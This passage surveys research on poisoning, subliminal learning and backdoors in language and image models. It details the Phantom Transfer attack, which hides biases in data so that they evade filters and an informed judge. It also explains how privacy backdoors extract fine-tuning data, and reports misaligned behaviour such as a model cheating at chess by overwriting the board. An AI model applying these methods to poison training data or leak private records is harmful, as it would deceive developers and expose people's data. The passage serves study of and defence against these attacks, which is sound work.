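| Random good data | 4.42 | 2.33 | 1.38 | 0.58 |
| Selected good data | 1.48 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.30 |
| Persona vector | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for changing outputs | 1.58 | 2.21 | 2.04 | 0.38 |
| Changed training prompt | 9.75 | 16.46 | 17.88 | 1.92 |

The good data amounted to only 5% extra. To select it, the researchers compared how surprising each good answer was to an aligned model and to several deliberately misaligned ones. With L for the average surprise per token, they ranked examples by

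$$s = \frac{L_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon},$$

where ε is a small constant that keeps very low values of L from dominating. An answer with losses of 2 and 1 scores about 1, and one with losses of 1.1 and 1 scores about 0.1. The first is more useful because a misaligned model would have to change more to produce it. The researchers also removed refusals, which had made the model's answers less coherent.

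The selected data cut misalignment by an average of 94.3%, compared with 96.6% for the persona vector. The persona vector method adds an "evil" direction to the model's representations during training, so that the weights don't have to move that way to fit the bad examples, and removes it afterwards. But the method stopped a smaller model from learning mathematics through reinforcement learning. Accuracy stayed at 66%, compared with 91% without the vector. The penalty for changing outputs prevented the model from learning arithmetic in which the symbols had new meanings, though it did no harm on questions in Faroese.

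Selected good data had neither drawback, but it left the narrow behaviour intact. The model trained on bad medical advice still gave harmful medical answers about 52% of the time. Kaczér and colleagues count this as an advantage for companies that sell fine-tuning, because their customers may want unusual behaviour. But for a developer who has unknowingly bought a poisoned medical dataset, the countermeasure protects other subjects and not medicine, which matters most. A cue from the training data might also bring back the broader misalignment, as happened with Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures.

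Inoculation prompting changes the training prompt by adding an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour, such as telling the model to be malicious. Training is then less likely to make the model malicious when the instruction is absent. In the table, this method cut misalignment by only 32% to 52%. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported reductions of 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has begun using the method to train its Claude models.

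The added instruction can become a trigger. When Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler data, most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, even in the unusual format. They made the claim nearly 100% of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored, and an instruction with the opposite meaning could also trigger it. In a separate test with wrong trivia answers, training GPT-4.1 on answers it had written reduced misalignment under the inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. This may partly explain Anthropic's better results, since a model also trains on its own output in reinforcement learning.

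Training GPT-4o on good data after insecure code repaired it better than mixing the two together. After the insecure code, training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations brought misalignment close to zero on plain questions and to 0.41% with the code template. In the original experiments, code-like prompts had raised the rate to 65%. The repair may not work for other kinds of tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training on conversations removed misalignment from conversations, but up to 70% of it remained when the model acted as an agent.

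## Can harmful behaviour pass through data that shows no sign of it?

Harmful behaviour can pass from one language model to another through ordinary-looking data, such as lists of numbers. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Someone could read every training example and find nothing wrong, whereas in emergent misalignment the examples are themselves bad, such as insecure code. The effect is usually strong only when both models start from the same weights, but a related attack called Phantom Transfer has worked between models from different companies.

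### The number experiments

Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in April 2026. Using a form of distillation, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything besides numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student was a fresh copy of the same model and did not receive the instruction, but it showed a preference for owls after training. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning, and students could inherit misalignment as well as a favourite animal.

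Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, repeated the number experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The share of answers naming the owl rose from 1.1% to 30.7% on average, but the result varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. When the teacher was instructed to be malicious, the student's share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 29.5%. In a Llama model, the malicious trait barely transferred (0.63%).

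The strength of the effect also depends on the task and the trait. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) used summaries of news stories instead of numbers. A preference for whales transferred almost completely, but a preference for giraffes didn't transfer.

Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Liu and colleagues tested more thoroughly whether traits pass between different models, using Qwen, Llama and Gemma. They trained each student on the quarter of a teacher's number lists that seemed most likely to affect it. A Qwen student trained on a malicious Qwen teacher's numbers gave misaligned answers 45.2% of the time. The rate was no higher than 0.83% in any of the six pairings of different models.

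### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights θ₀, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change Δ. Let z(θ) be the list of outputs that a model with weights θ produces on the training inputs. For a small change,

$$z(\theta_0 + \Delta) \approx z(\theta_0) + J\Delta,$$

where J is a table showing how fast each output changes with each weight. The student tries to match the teacher's outputs by minimising the squared error

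$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z(\theta) - z(\theta_0+\Delta)\rVert^2.$$

At θ₀, the gradient of this loss is approximately −JᵀJΔ. The student's first step moves against the gradient, so with step size η it changes the weights by

$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top}J\Delta, \qquad \Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step can't point away from the teacher's change. Their inner product is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on the teacher's outputs for these inputs. This holds whatever the inputs are about.

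The argument assumes that the teacher has changed only a little, that the student takes one small step of plain gradient descent, and that the student trains on the teacher's outputs directly rather than on words sampled from them. It also requires the two models to share a starting point. Otherwise, the gap between their outputs would include all their other differences, and the student would have a different J, so the inner product would no longer reduce to a squared length.

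The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student acquires the trait. Suppose a model has two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2), and the teacher's change is Δ = (0.3, −0.1). Then JΔ is 0.1, and a step with η = 0.1 changes the student's weights by (0.01, 0.02). The inner product with the teacher's change is 0.003 − 0.002 = 0.001, which is positive, as the theorem guarantees. But the student's second weight has increased, while the teacher's decreased, so if the trait depends mainly on that weight, the student has moved away from the trait.

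Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, found this kind of limit in small image models. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals while still reading handwritten digits correctly, then trained a student to match only its digit outputs. In a very narrow network, the student confused the two about 41% as often as the teacher. In convolutional networks, it hardly ever did, because the digit outputs contained almost no information about the change. They also note that the theorem covers only the first step. J changes as the weights move, so later steps may go in a different direction.

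### Skills, backdoors and cheating

Most early experiments transferred simple traits that a one-line instruction can also produce. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) tested more complex traits in Qwen models, using the same base model for teacher and student each time. The table gives its strongest results.

| Trait | Data that carried it | Teacher | Student | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
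| Predicting an arbitrary function | Lists of words and general answers | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 for a simple linear formula |
| Counting letters | General answers | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French after a female name | Numbers | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% after a male name or no name |
| Cheating at chess | Numbers | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The first row gives the share of the variation in the correct answers that the model's predictions explain. The function was a small neural network with random weights, so the student can't have seen it in pretraining. The student still learned part of the function from text with all digits removed, but only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. When it trained on the teacher's text alone, it learned to answer in the right format, but its predictions were worthless.

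That difference matters for security because an attacker who only publishes a dataset supplies text, not probabilities. Letter counting and the French backdoor both transferred through text alone, but the backdoor needed 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000, and its success rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. With probabilities, the rate ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across three students. The backdoor also worked for 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher's training had not included.

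In the chess task, the model plays a strong chess program and can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on a cheating teacher's numbers won 43.2% of games. Those trained on numbers from ordinary or randomly altered teachers cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers does not by itself explain the result. The students again had access to the teacher's probabilities, and each student's rate comes from only 64 games. For the first three tasks, the strongest results also required adapters limited to the model's attention layers, which Dubiński and colleagues say is not standard practice.

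### Rival explanations

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the student learns a single steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's representations. They estimated the direction by comparing the teacher's representations with and without its instruction. Removing it while the teacher wrote numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer. Adding it to a model with no instruction produced numbers that passed on the trait. Different models represent the same concept differently, which would explain why transfer between them fails.

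Skills fit this account less well. Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector directly on the arbitrary function, and it scored 0.39, about the same as the student's 0.38. When they shifted every input by 0.5, the vector's score fell to 0.11, while the student's fell only to 0.29. The student had evidently learned something that a single vector at one layer could not reproduce.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) attribute the effect to accidental links that the teacher's and student's weights share, such as one between owls and certain numbers. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful links, but the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. They also found that students of instructed teachers did not imitate a steering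 vector, contrary to Blank and colleagues' finding. The two teams calculated their vectors differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

A third explanation is that the whole effect is a by-product of LoRA. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer peaked at an intermediate adapter size, disappeared with full fine-tuning, and was sensitive to the system prompt. In one test, a student named the wolf in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers with the same system prompt as in training and in 12.9% with no system prompt.

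The strongest evidence against this account comes from *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), which produced the effect in a Pythia model of 160 million weights with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent. So the effect doesn't require LoRA. It also doesn't require adaptive optimisers, which scale the step for each weight separately and which Blank and colleagues had thought essential.

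Tang and colleagues also compared models that shared different parts of their pretraining. They counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
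| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not strictly necessary, but without it even the successful transfers were small. The theorem guarantees that the first training step helps under a certain condition, but it doesn't rule out transfer when that condition isn't met. The best results between different Pythia models often took so much training that the student's general language ability suffered.

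Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number comes first in the teacher's lists. Tang and colleagues counted these frequencies, then made new lists by drawing every number at random according to them. The new lists retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments with larger chatbots, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the signal probably takes different forms in different models.

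### Phantom Transfer

An attacker who wants to use number lists needs a copy of the developer's base model, and few developers would fine-tune a product on lists of random numbers. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that avoids both problems. The attacker supplies an ordinary-looking set of questions and answers, and the developer trains a model on it.

The questions come from the Alpaca dataset. The attacker instructs a teacher to admire a target, such as Ronald Reagan, and to answer briefly. For example, the teacher defines an API as "A software intermediary." The attacker then deletes answers that match any of about 100 patterns related to the target, and has a second model rate the rest three times for any favourable sentiment. The remaining answers look like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. To measure the attack, the researchers asked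 the finished model 50 versions of a question about its favourite leader, religion or country.

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 ways of cleaning the data, including a control that removed a tenth of the examples at random. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on data from a Gemma 3 teacher.

| Target | A tenth removed at random | Filtered by a judge that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
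|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The judge, a language model given a full description of the attack and its target, flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Filters based on unusual word frequencies did no better. Four methods for finding odd groups of examples in a numerical representation of the text also failed. Even a classifier trained on real poisoned examples stopped only the Stalin attack.

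The judge's failure is not very surprising, because the attacker had already given the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, a description of the attack and used it to remove anything suspicious. A different judge might have caught more. In the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing cut mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24%, a larger drop than the researchers' phrase "marginal reductions" suggests. But 24% is still far too high for a developer to rely on paraphrasing.

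The attack didn't need a shared starting model. Data from Gemma 3 made a Qwen model name Reagan 96% of the time and a Llama model 74%, while models trained on clean data never did. Gemma 4, from the teacher's own family, reached only 6%. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations between wording and subjects during pretraining, and that the answers carry faint traces of these. Some answers that the judge removed from the pro-UK data fit this explanation, as they contained British expressions such as "bin liners". If it is right, the data does contain a sign of the trait, but one too weak to see in any single answer. The attack was stronger with open-ended questions, which leave more room for such traces.

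The attacker needs to control much of the dataset. In the main tests, every example was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean data, success depended on the percentage poisoned, so 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a fixed number of poisoned documents was enough regardless of the amount of clean text. Phantom Transfer therefore suits a dishonest data supplier better than someone who can add only a few pages. The tests covered only favourable opinions, so they don't show whether the method could pass on something like insecure coding.

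Draganov and colleagues also made a backdoored version, in which mentions of Reagan made the model favour Catholicism. Half of its training data was clean. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped the attack. Direct questioning after training raised suspicion about the ordinary pro-Reagan models every time, and about a clean model 30% of the time. It worked much less well on the backdoored models.

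### Limiting the trait during training

Choosing a student with a different base model from the teacher's is a sensible precaution against the number-list effect, but it wouldn't stop Phantom Transfer. Liu and colleagues instead limit how far training can move the student towards a particular trait. They calculate a score, c, from the probabilities the model gives to a fixed set of answers, and set it to zero at the start. They then add to the training loss the penalty

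$$\lambda\Big[\max(0,\; c-\tau_{high})^2 + \max(0,\; \tau_{low}-c)^2\Big],$$

where τ_low and τ_high mark the normal range of the score and λ sets the penalty's strength. If the range runs from −0.1 to 0.1 and c reaches 0.4, the bracket equals 0.09. Inside the range there is no penalty, and the student learns as usual.

In the Qwen model, this reduced misaligned answers from 29.5% to 6.4% and owl answers from 30.7% to 1.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. Llama lost about four points of accuracy in the animal tests. The main drawback is that the developer must already know which trait to look for.

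Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, searches for an unknown trait. It assumes that a teacher passes on its trait in much the same way whatever it writes about, while the skills it passes on differ from task to task. The developer fine-tunes the same base model separately on several of the teacher's datasets and compares the changes in the weights. If Δ̄ is the average change and S describes how the changes vary and vary together, the estimated trait direction is

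$$\hat u \;\propto\; S^{-1}\bar\Delta.$$

When the trait and the skill vary independently, this amounts to dividing each average by its variance. Suppose three datasets change the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait direction, and by 2, 6 and 10 along a perpendicular skill direction. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average change mostly reflects the skill. The variances are 0.02 and 10.67, so dividing gives 50 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill, and the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

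The developer can then exaggerate the direction to find out what it means. In one test, the altered model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal when asked unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. Removing the right amount of the direction suppressed the preference without harming performance on the tasks measured.

STIFLE always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone has to interpret the result. It also needs varied datasets from one teacher, and Egan and colleagues used nine for each estimate. They tested only animal preferences in one Qwen model with LoRA adapters. The method might miss a backdoor, because the teacher may not express it consistently across tasks. The researchers leave that case to future work.

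## Can transfer be used to steal private data or take over a model for other work?

Yes, a tampered pretrained model can leak the private data a developer later uses to fine-tune it, and attackers can make some models do work their developers never intended. Unlike the backdoors in earlier sections, which cause wrong or harmful answers, a privacy backdoor can expose a model's training data even when the model answers every user correctly.

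### A model that records its training data

*Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) shows how an attacker can edit a pretrained model so that fine-tuning copies individual training examples into its weights. The developer adds a new last layer and trains the whole model as usual. In the main version of the attack, the attacker needs a copy of the fine-tuned model to read out the examples.

The trap is a single unit of the network, which computes

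$$h = \max(0,\; w\cdot x + b),$$

where x is the unit's input, w is its list of weights and b is a number called the bias. While w · x + b is negative, the unit outputs zero and training leaves its weights alone. The attacker chooses w and b so that only a few training examples switch the unit on. Let g be the rate at which the training loss L rises with the unit's output h. The gradients are then

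$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = g\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = g.$$

A training step of size η therefore changes w by −ηgx and b by −ηg. Dividing the first change by the second gives x, the training example. The attacker can compute both changes because they know the starting values of w and b, and they don't need to know η or g because both cancel in the division.

For example, suppose w is (1, 1, 1), b is −1.5 and the private example is (0.2, 0.5, 0.9). The three numbers in the example add up to 1.6, so the unit switches on with an output of 0.1. If ηg is 2, the step changes w to (0.6, 0, −0.8) and b to −3.5. The weights have changed by (−0.4, −1, −1.8) and the bias by −2. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change recovers the private example, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9).

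The unit must then stop updating, because a second example would mix with the first. If (0.8, 0.1, 0.4) caused a step of the same size, the same division would give (0.5, 0.3, 0.65), the average of the two examples, which matches neither. In this case the update has shut the unit off. With inputs between 0 and 1, w · x + b can now be at most 0.6 − 3.5 = −2.9, so no such input can switch the unit on again.

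This shutdown requires g to be large and positive. The attacker makes g large by connecting the unit to the rest of the network through a very large weight. When the unit fires, its signal overwhelms everything else and the model picks an almost arbitrary class. If that class is wrong, lowering the unit's output would reduce the loss, so g is positive and the unit shuts down. If the class is right, g is negative, so the unit responds more strongly and keeps firing. With C classes, the chance of this failure is about 1/C.

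Feng and Tramèr put 64 traps in a small image model and fine-tuned it on 10,000 pictures in ten classes. Perfectly adjusted traps would capture about 58 pictures on average, and most of the reconstructions shown in the paper are almost indistinguishable from the originals. Capturing a sentence is harder, because a language model processes each word separately and the traps might record words from different sentences. The researchers solved this by labelling each word with its position and an average of the whole sentence, so that a group of traps activates for one sentence only. They recovered 16 texts in one run from a BERT model fine-tuned on 5,452 questions. At least 13 contained a complete training question, such as "how is easter sunday's date determined?", some with stray words at the end.

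That is about 0.2% of the dataset. The traps also use some of the model's capacity. An image transformer's accuracy at recognizing 101 kinds of object fell from 95.0% to 82.6%, which might lead a developer to choose another model. The transformer results exclude runs in which the traps ruined the fine-tuning. Feng and Tramèr did not test LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and would probably require a different trap.

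An attacker who can only query the finished model can sometimes also recover the data. In the small image model, the attacker raises one input value until the trap switches on, which reveals the ratio between the bias and one weight. Repeating this for every input value recovered a training picture in fewer than 10,000 queries. The queries must contain values that no real picture would have, so a service that accepts only ordinary image files would block this version.

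### Asking a language model for its training data

Language models can leak much more through queries alone. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to a secret instruction by repeating verbatim a user request from their training data that began with a given word. A developer then fine-tuned each model on private requests and answers. Afterwards, the same instruction made the models repeat the developer's requests, because they had learned to reproduce whatever requests they were trained on.

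The tests used four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion weights and two datasets of 5,000 examples. The attack recovered up to 76.3% of the requests exactly. When the attacker knew every opening word and how many requests began with it, the figure reached 94.9%. Some requests would have leaked without the backdoor, but it greatly increased the leakage. In one comparison, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model leaked 39.6% of the requests with the backdoor and 9.1% without it.

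An attacker can guess the opening words fairly easily, since 50 common ones covered 88.5% of the requests in one of the datasets. The number of queries is a bigger obstacle. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 answers for each opening word, so trying 50 words could take 100,000 queries, which a developer might notice or limit.

Longer fine-tuning made the leak worse, and LoRA reduced it only slightly. Changing what the model is trained to predict reduced it much more. By default, the fine-tuning software in these tests trains a model to predict the users' requests as well as the answers. When the researchers left the requests out of the training loss, the closest of ten attempts had an average match of 14.3% with the original, down from 63.5%. Zhang and colleagues treat training on the requests as a condition of the attack and call the defences they tried unsatisfactory. But a developer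 who only needs the model to learn the answers could easily leave the requests out.

### Telling whether a record was used

Sometimes an attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developer trained on it. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis. This attack, called membership inference, usually relies on models having a lower loss on examples they have trained on.

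Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, tampered with pretrained models to widen this difference for chosen target records. For CLIP, the attacker minimises

$$\alpha\,\bar L_{ordinary} - (1-\alpha)\,\bar L_{target},$$

where each L̄ is an average loss and α sets the balance between them. This keeps the model useful but makes its loss on the targets unusually high. Fine-tuning then brings the loss down sharply for the targets in the developer's data and much less for the others. For language models, the researchers changed the minus sign to a plus, so that the model memorises all the targets before release. Fine-tuning refreshes its memory of those in the developer's data, and it tends to forget the rest.

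The table shows the share of used records that the attacker identified while wrongly flagging 1% of unused ones.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary pretrained model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet pictures | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| Text with personal details | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Text with personal details, using LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| Medical notes with invented patients | 2.4% | 93.3% |

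Even at the higher rates, an attacker wrongly flags many records when few of the suspected records are in the data. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 are. At 87.4%, the attacker finds 87 of them but also flags 99 of the others, so more than half of the flagged records are not in the data. The language tests also made the attack easier, because Wen and colleagues put each personal record into the fine-tuning data ten times, which makes it easier to memorise. When the attacker could see only the model's five most likely next tokens, the rate fell from 87.4% to 44.8%.

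### Leaks from the pretraining data

A model that someone else has fine-tuned can also leak data from the first stage of its training (pretraining), even if nobody has tampered with it. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a picture of a dugong, a sea mammal. The fine-tuned model has no "dugong" label, but it answers "elephant" or "platypus" more confidently if that picture was in its pretraining data.

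To exploit this, the attacker trains 128 models of their own, about half of them with the picture in question, and fine-tunes them all for a task like the developer's. A small classifier then learns to tell the two groups apart by their outputs. The test's AUC, the chance that it gives a used picture a higher score than an unused one, was 0.78 for the fine-tuned model, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A test with direct access to the pretrained model reached 0.83. These conditions favoured the attacker, because the developer froze the pretrained layers and the new task only sorted the same kinds of picture into broader classes. The attacker also needs data like that used in both stages and knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

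### What differential privacy guarantees and costs

Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model. A training method M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

Smaller values of ε and δ make the guarantee stronger. The usual method limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every training step.

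The definition directly limits membership tests. If S is the set of models for which the attacker concludes a record was present, the detection rate can't exceed e^ε times the false alarm rate, plus δ. With a 1% false alarm rate and a negligible δ, an ε of 1 limits detection to 2.7%, an ε of 4 limits it to about 55%, and an ε of 8 gives practically no protection. The limit holds even if the pretrained model was tampered with, but it applies to one copy of a record. If a record appears ten times, the guarantee is only as strong as if ε were ten times as large.

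Feng and Tramèr showed that accepting a large ε is unsafe when the model is untrusted. Developers have often accepted one because they believed real leaks stay well below the theoretical maximum. Feng and Tramèr built a unit that responds only to one target record, which brings the leak close to that maximum. In their idealised estimates, the leak to an attacker who saw only the final model's outputs corresponded to between 64% and 73% of the stated ε.

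Differential privacy can severely reduce a model's accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 5,000 mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 14.0% to 1.2% with an ε of 4. Even with an ε of 100, which guarantees almost no privacy, accuracy was only 4.6%. Extraction failed at every setting, though perhaps partly because the model had learned so little. Training also took about 1.5 times as much time and memory.

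Private fine-tuning doesn't protect the pretraining data, because the pretrained model has already learned from it. Abascal and colleagues point out that someone whose record is in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data may therefore get less protection than one would expect from the developer's ε.

### Reprogramming a model through its inputs

An attacker can also use someone else's model for a task of their own without changing a single weight. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, placed a small picture inside a large frame of coloured pixels and submitted the result to an ImageNet classifier. To count squares, for instance, they decided that "white shark" would mean three squares and "ostrich" ten. They then adjusted the frame until the classifier gave the right labels. If P is the frame, X is the small picture on a blank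 background and h(y) is the ImageNet label standing for the correct answer y, the attacker minimises

$$-\log \Pr\big(h(y) \mid X + P\big)$$

over many training pictures, with a small penalty to prevent overfitting. The finished frame works for new pictures too.

The frame can do this only because the network is nonlinear. If the classifier's score were twice the picture plus three times the frame, the frame would shift the score by the same amount whatever the picture showed. In a real network, the frame can change how later layers respond to the picture.

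Across six classifiers, the reprogrammed models counted squares correctly at least 97.6% of the time and classified handwritten digits correctly 95.0% to 97.5% of the time. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs was much lower, at 58.6% to 69.1%. Elsayed and colleagues thought the classifiers might be reusing what they had learned about images, so they scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way. Accuracy stayed at about 97%, which suggests that visual knowledge isn't the explanation. Training still mattered, because five of the six networks scored below 46% on unscrambled digits with random weights. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) describes the conditions for success as still largely a mystery.

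A classifier trained to resist adversarial examples was just as easy to reprogram. The original attack needs the model's weights, but *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes later work that used only queries. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) extends the idea to text with a learned rule for rewriting the input, since an attacker can't change a word slightly, as they can a pixel's colour. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that a spammer could use a photo service's classifier to solve the picture puzzles that keep automated accounts out of websites.

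### Hijacking a model through its training data

Model hijacking achieves a similar result by poisoning the developer's data. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021), in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, taught a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs to perform a second task on pictures of faces. Adding the faces directly works best, but the developer could easily spot them, so the attacker uses another model to disguise each face as a picture that fits the developer's dataset. In one test, the hijacked classifier was 73.7% accurate on the hidden task and lost 3.8% of its performance on its original task.

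A backdoor normally links a trigger to a particular answer, whereas a hijacked model has to tell the attacker's inputs apart, which *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning* (2024) describes as harder. In the original hijacking method, the hidden task couldn't have more classes than the developer's task, but *CAMH* (2024) removes this limit.

Saving money is a weak motive for attacks on models this small. *Vera Verto* (2024) puts the cost of renting a suitable graphics processor at $0.99 to $2.48 an hour, so training a separate classifier would usually be easier than poisoning someone else's. According to the paper, the main threat is that an attacker could make a company's model provide an illegal or unethical service without the company's knowledge, and the company could be blamed for it.

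Hijacking may not require poisoned data. *SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that performs other tasks using what a trained model has already learned, and reports high accuracy on models deployed through Amazon's cloud service. Unused capacity in oversized models may make the attack easier, so the paper proposes compressing them.

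## Can a tampered pretrained model be detected before use?

Scanners have found most of the simpler backdoors in published tests, but they miss some kinds entirely, so a clean result doesn't prove that a model is safe. A tester can't recognise a backdoor from a model's ordinary answers, so most scanners try to reconstruct the trigger. This works best when the trigger is small or fixed and already has an effect in the model under test. Attacks activated by fine-tuning suppress that effect until after the model's release.

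### Reconstructing the trigger

Making a classifier label every picture a stop sign normally takes a large change to the pictures, because most look nothing like one. If a small sticker is enough, someone has probably trained the model to respond to it. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) turned this idea into a scanner for image classifiers, which requires the model and a set of clean images.

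The scanner describes a possible trigger by a pattern of colours, Δ, and a mask, m, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). An image x with the trigger becomes x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ. For each class t, the scanner looks for the pattern and mask that minimise

$$\ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over the clean images. Here f is the classifier, ℓ is small when it answers t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, or roughly the number of pixels replaced. λ balances the two terms so that the trigger sends more than 99% of the images to class t while staying as small as possible.

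After repeating this for every class, the scanner checks whether one mask is unusually small. It measures how far each mask size lies from the median, and takes the median of those distances, called the MAD. The anomaly index of a class with an unusually small mask is

$$\frac{\text{median size} - |m_t|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

and an index above 2 marks the class as a likely target. Suppose a model has seven classes with mask sizes of 30, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130 pixels. The median is 100 and the MAD is 20, so the first class has an index of 70/29.65 = 2.36, and the scanner flags it.

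Wang and colleagues tested six models with backdoors and a clean version of each. The index was above 3 for all six tampered models and below 2 for all the clean ones. One of the six was a face model built by transfer learning, but its backdoor came from poisoned fine-tuning data, so the target class was among the model's outputs and could be detected.

The tester can also use the reconstructed trigger to repair the model, by adding it to clean images, keeping the correct labels and training the model briefly on them. This reduced the attack success rate to 6.70% or less in all six models, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. Training on clean images alone left the rate above 93% in four of the six.

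Large triggers are harder to find. On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse missed triggers that covered more than about a fifth of the image. It was also less reliable when more than eight of the 43 classes had their own backdoors, because the small masks no longer stood out. It can also raise false alarms. In a model that recognised 1,283 people, it flagged the backdoor's target and 23 other people. *Pick your Poison* (2023) explains that false alarms can occur because some classes have natural shortcuts. For one image classifier, Neural Cleanse reconstructed a pattern that looked like an airplane, which made the model answer "airplane".

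### Scanning an encoder without classes

A released encoder has no classes for Neural Cleanse to try. The tester can train a classifier on top of it, but needs to guess a task that includes the attacker's target. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tampered with an encoder so that it represented images with the trigger much like images of the house number "1". A house-number classifier built on this encoder had an anomaly index of 2.18, just above the detection threshold. Classifiers of everyday objects and traffic signs built on the same encoder scored 1.23 and 1.49, so Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor. Even including the target class may not be enough, since Neural Cleanse also missed the BadEncoder backdoors that Jia and colleagues tested.

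Feng and colleagues' own scanner, DECREE, instead relies on the fact that a backdoored encoder gives all images with the trigger almost the same representation. In one such encoder, the average cosine similarity between random images was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, adding the same trigger raised the similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29.

DECREE therefore looks for the smallest mask that makes N different images look alike to the encoder g:

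$$\min_{m,\Delta}\,|m| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q}\cos\big(g(x'_p),\, g(x'_q)\big) > 0.99.$$

The scanner flags the encoder if the mask amounts to less than a tenth of the image. For a 32-by-32-pixel image, the limit is about 102 pixels. The tester doesn't need to know the downstream task or the target, and can use images unrelated to the pretraining data.

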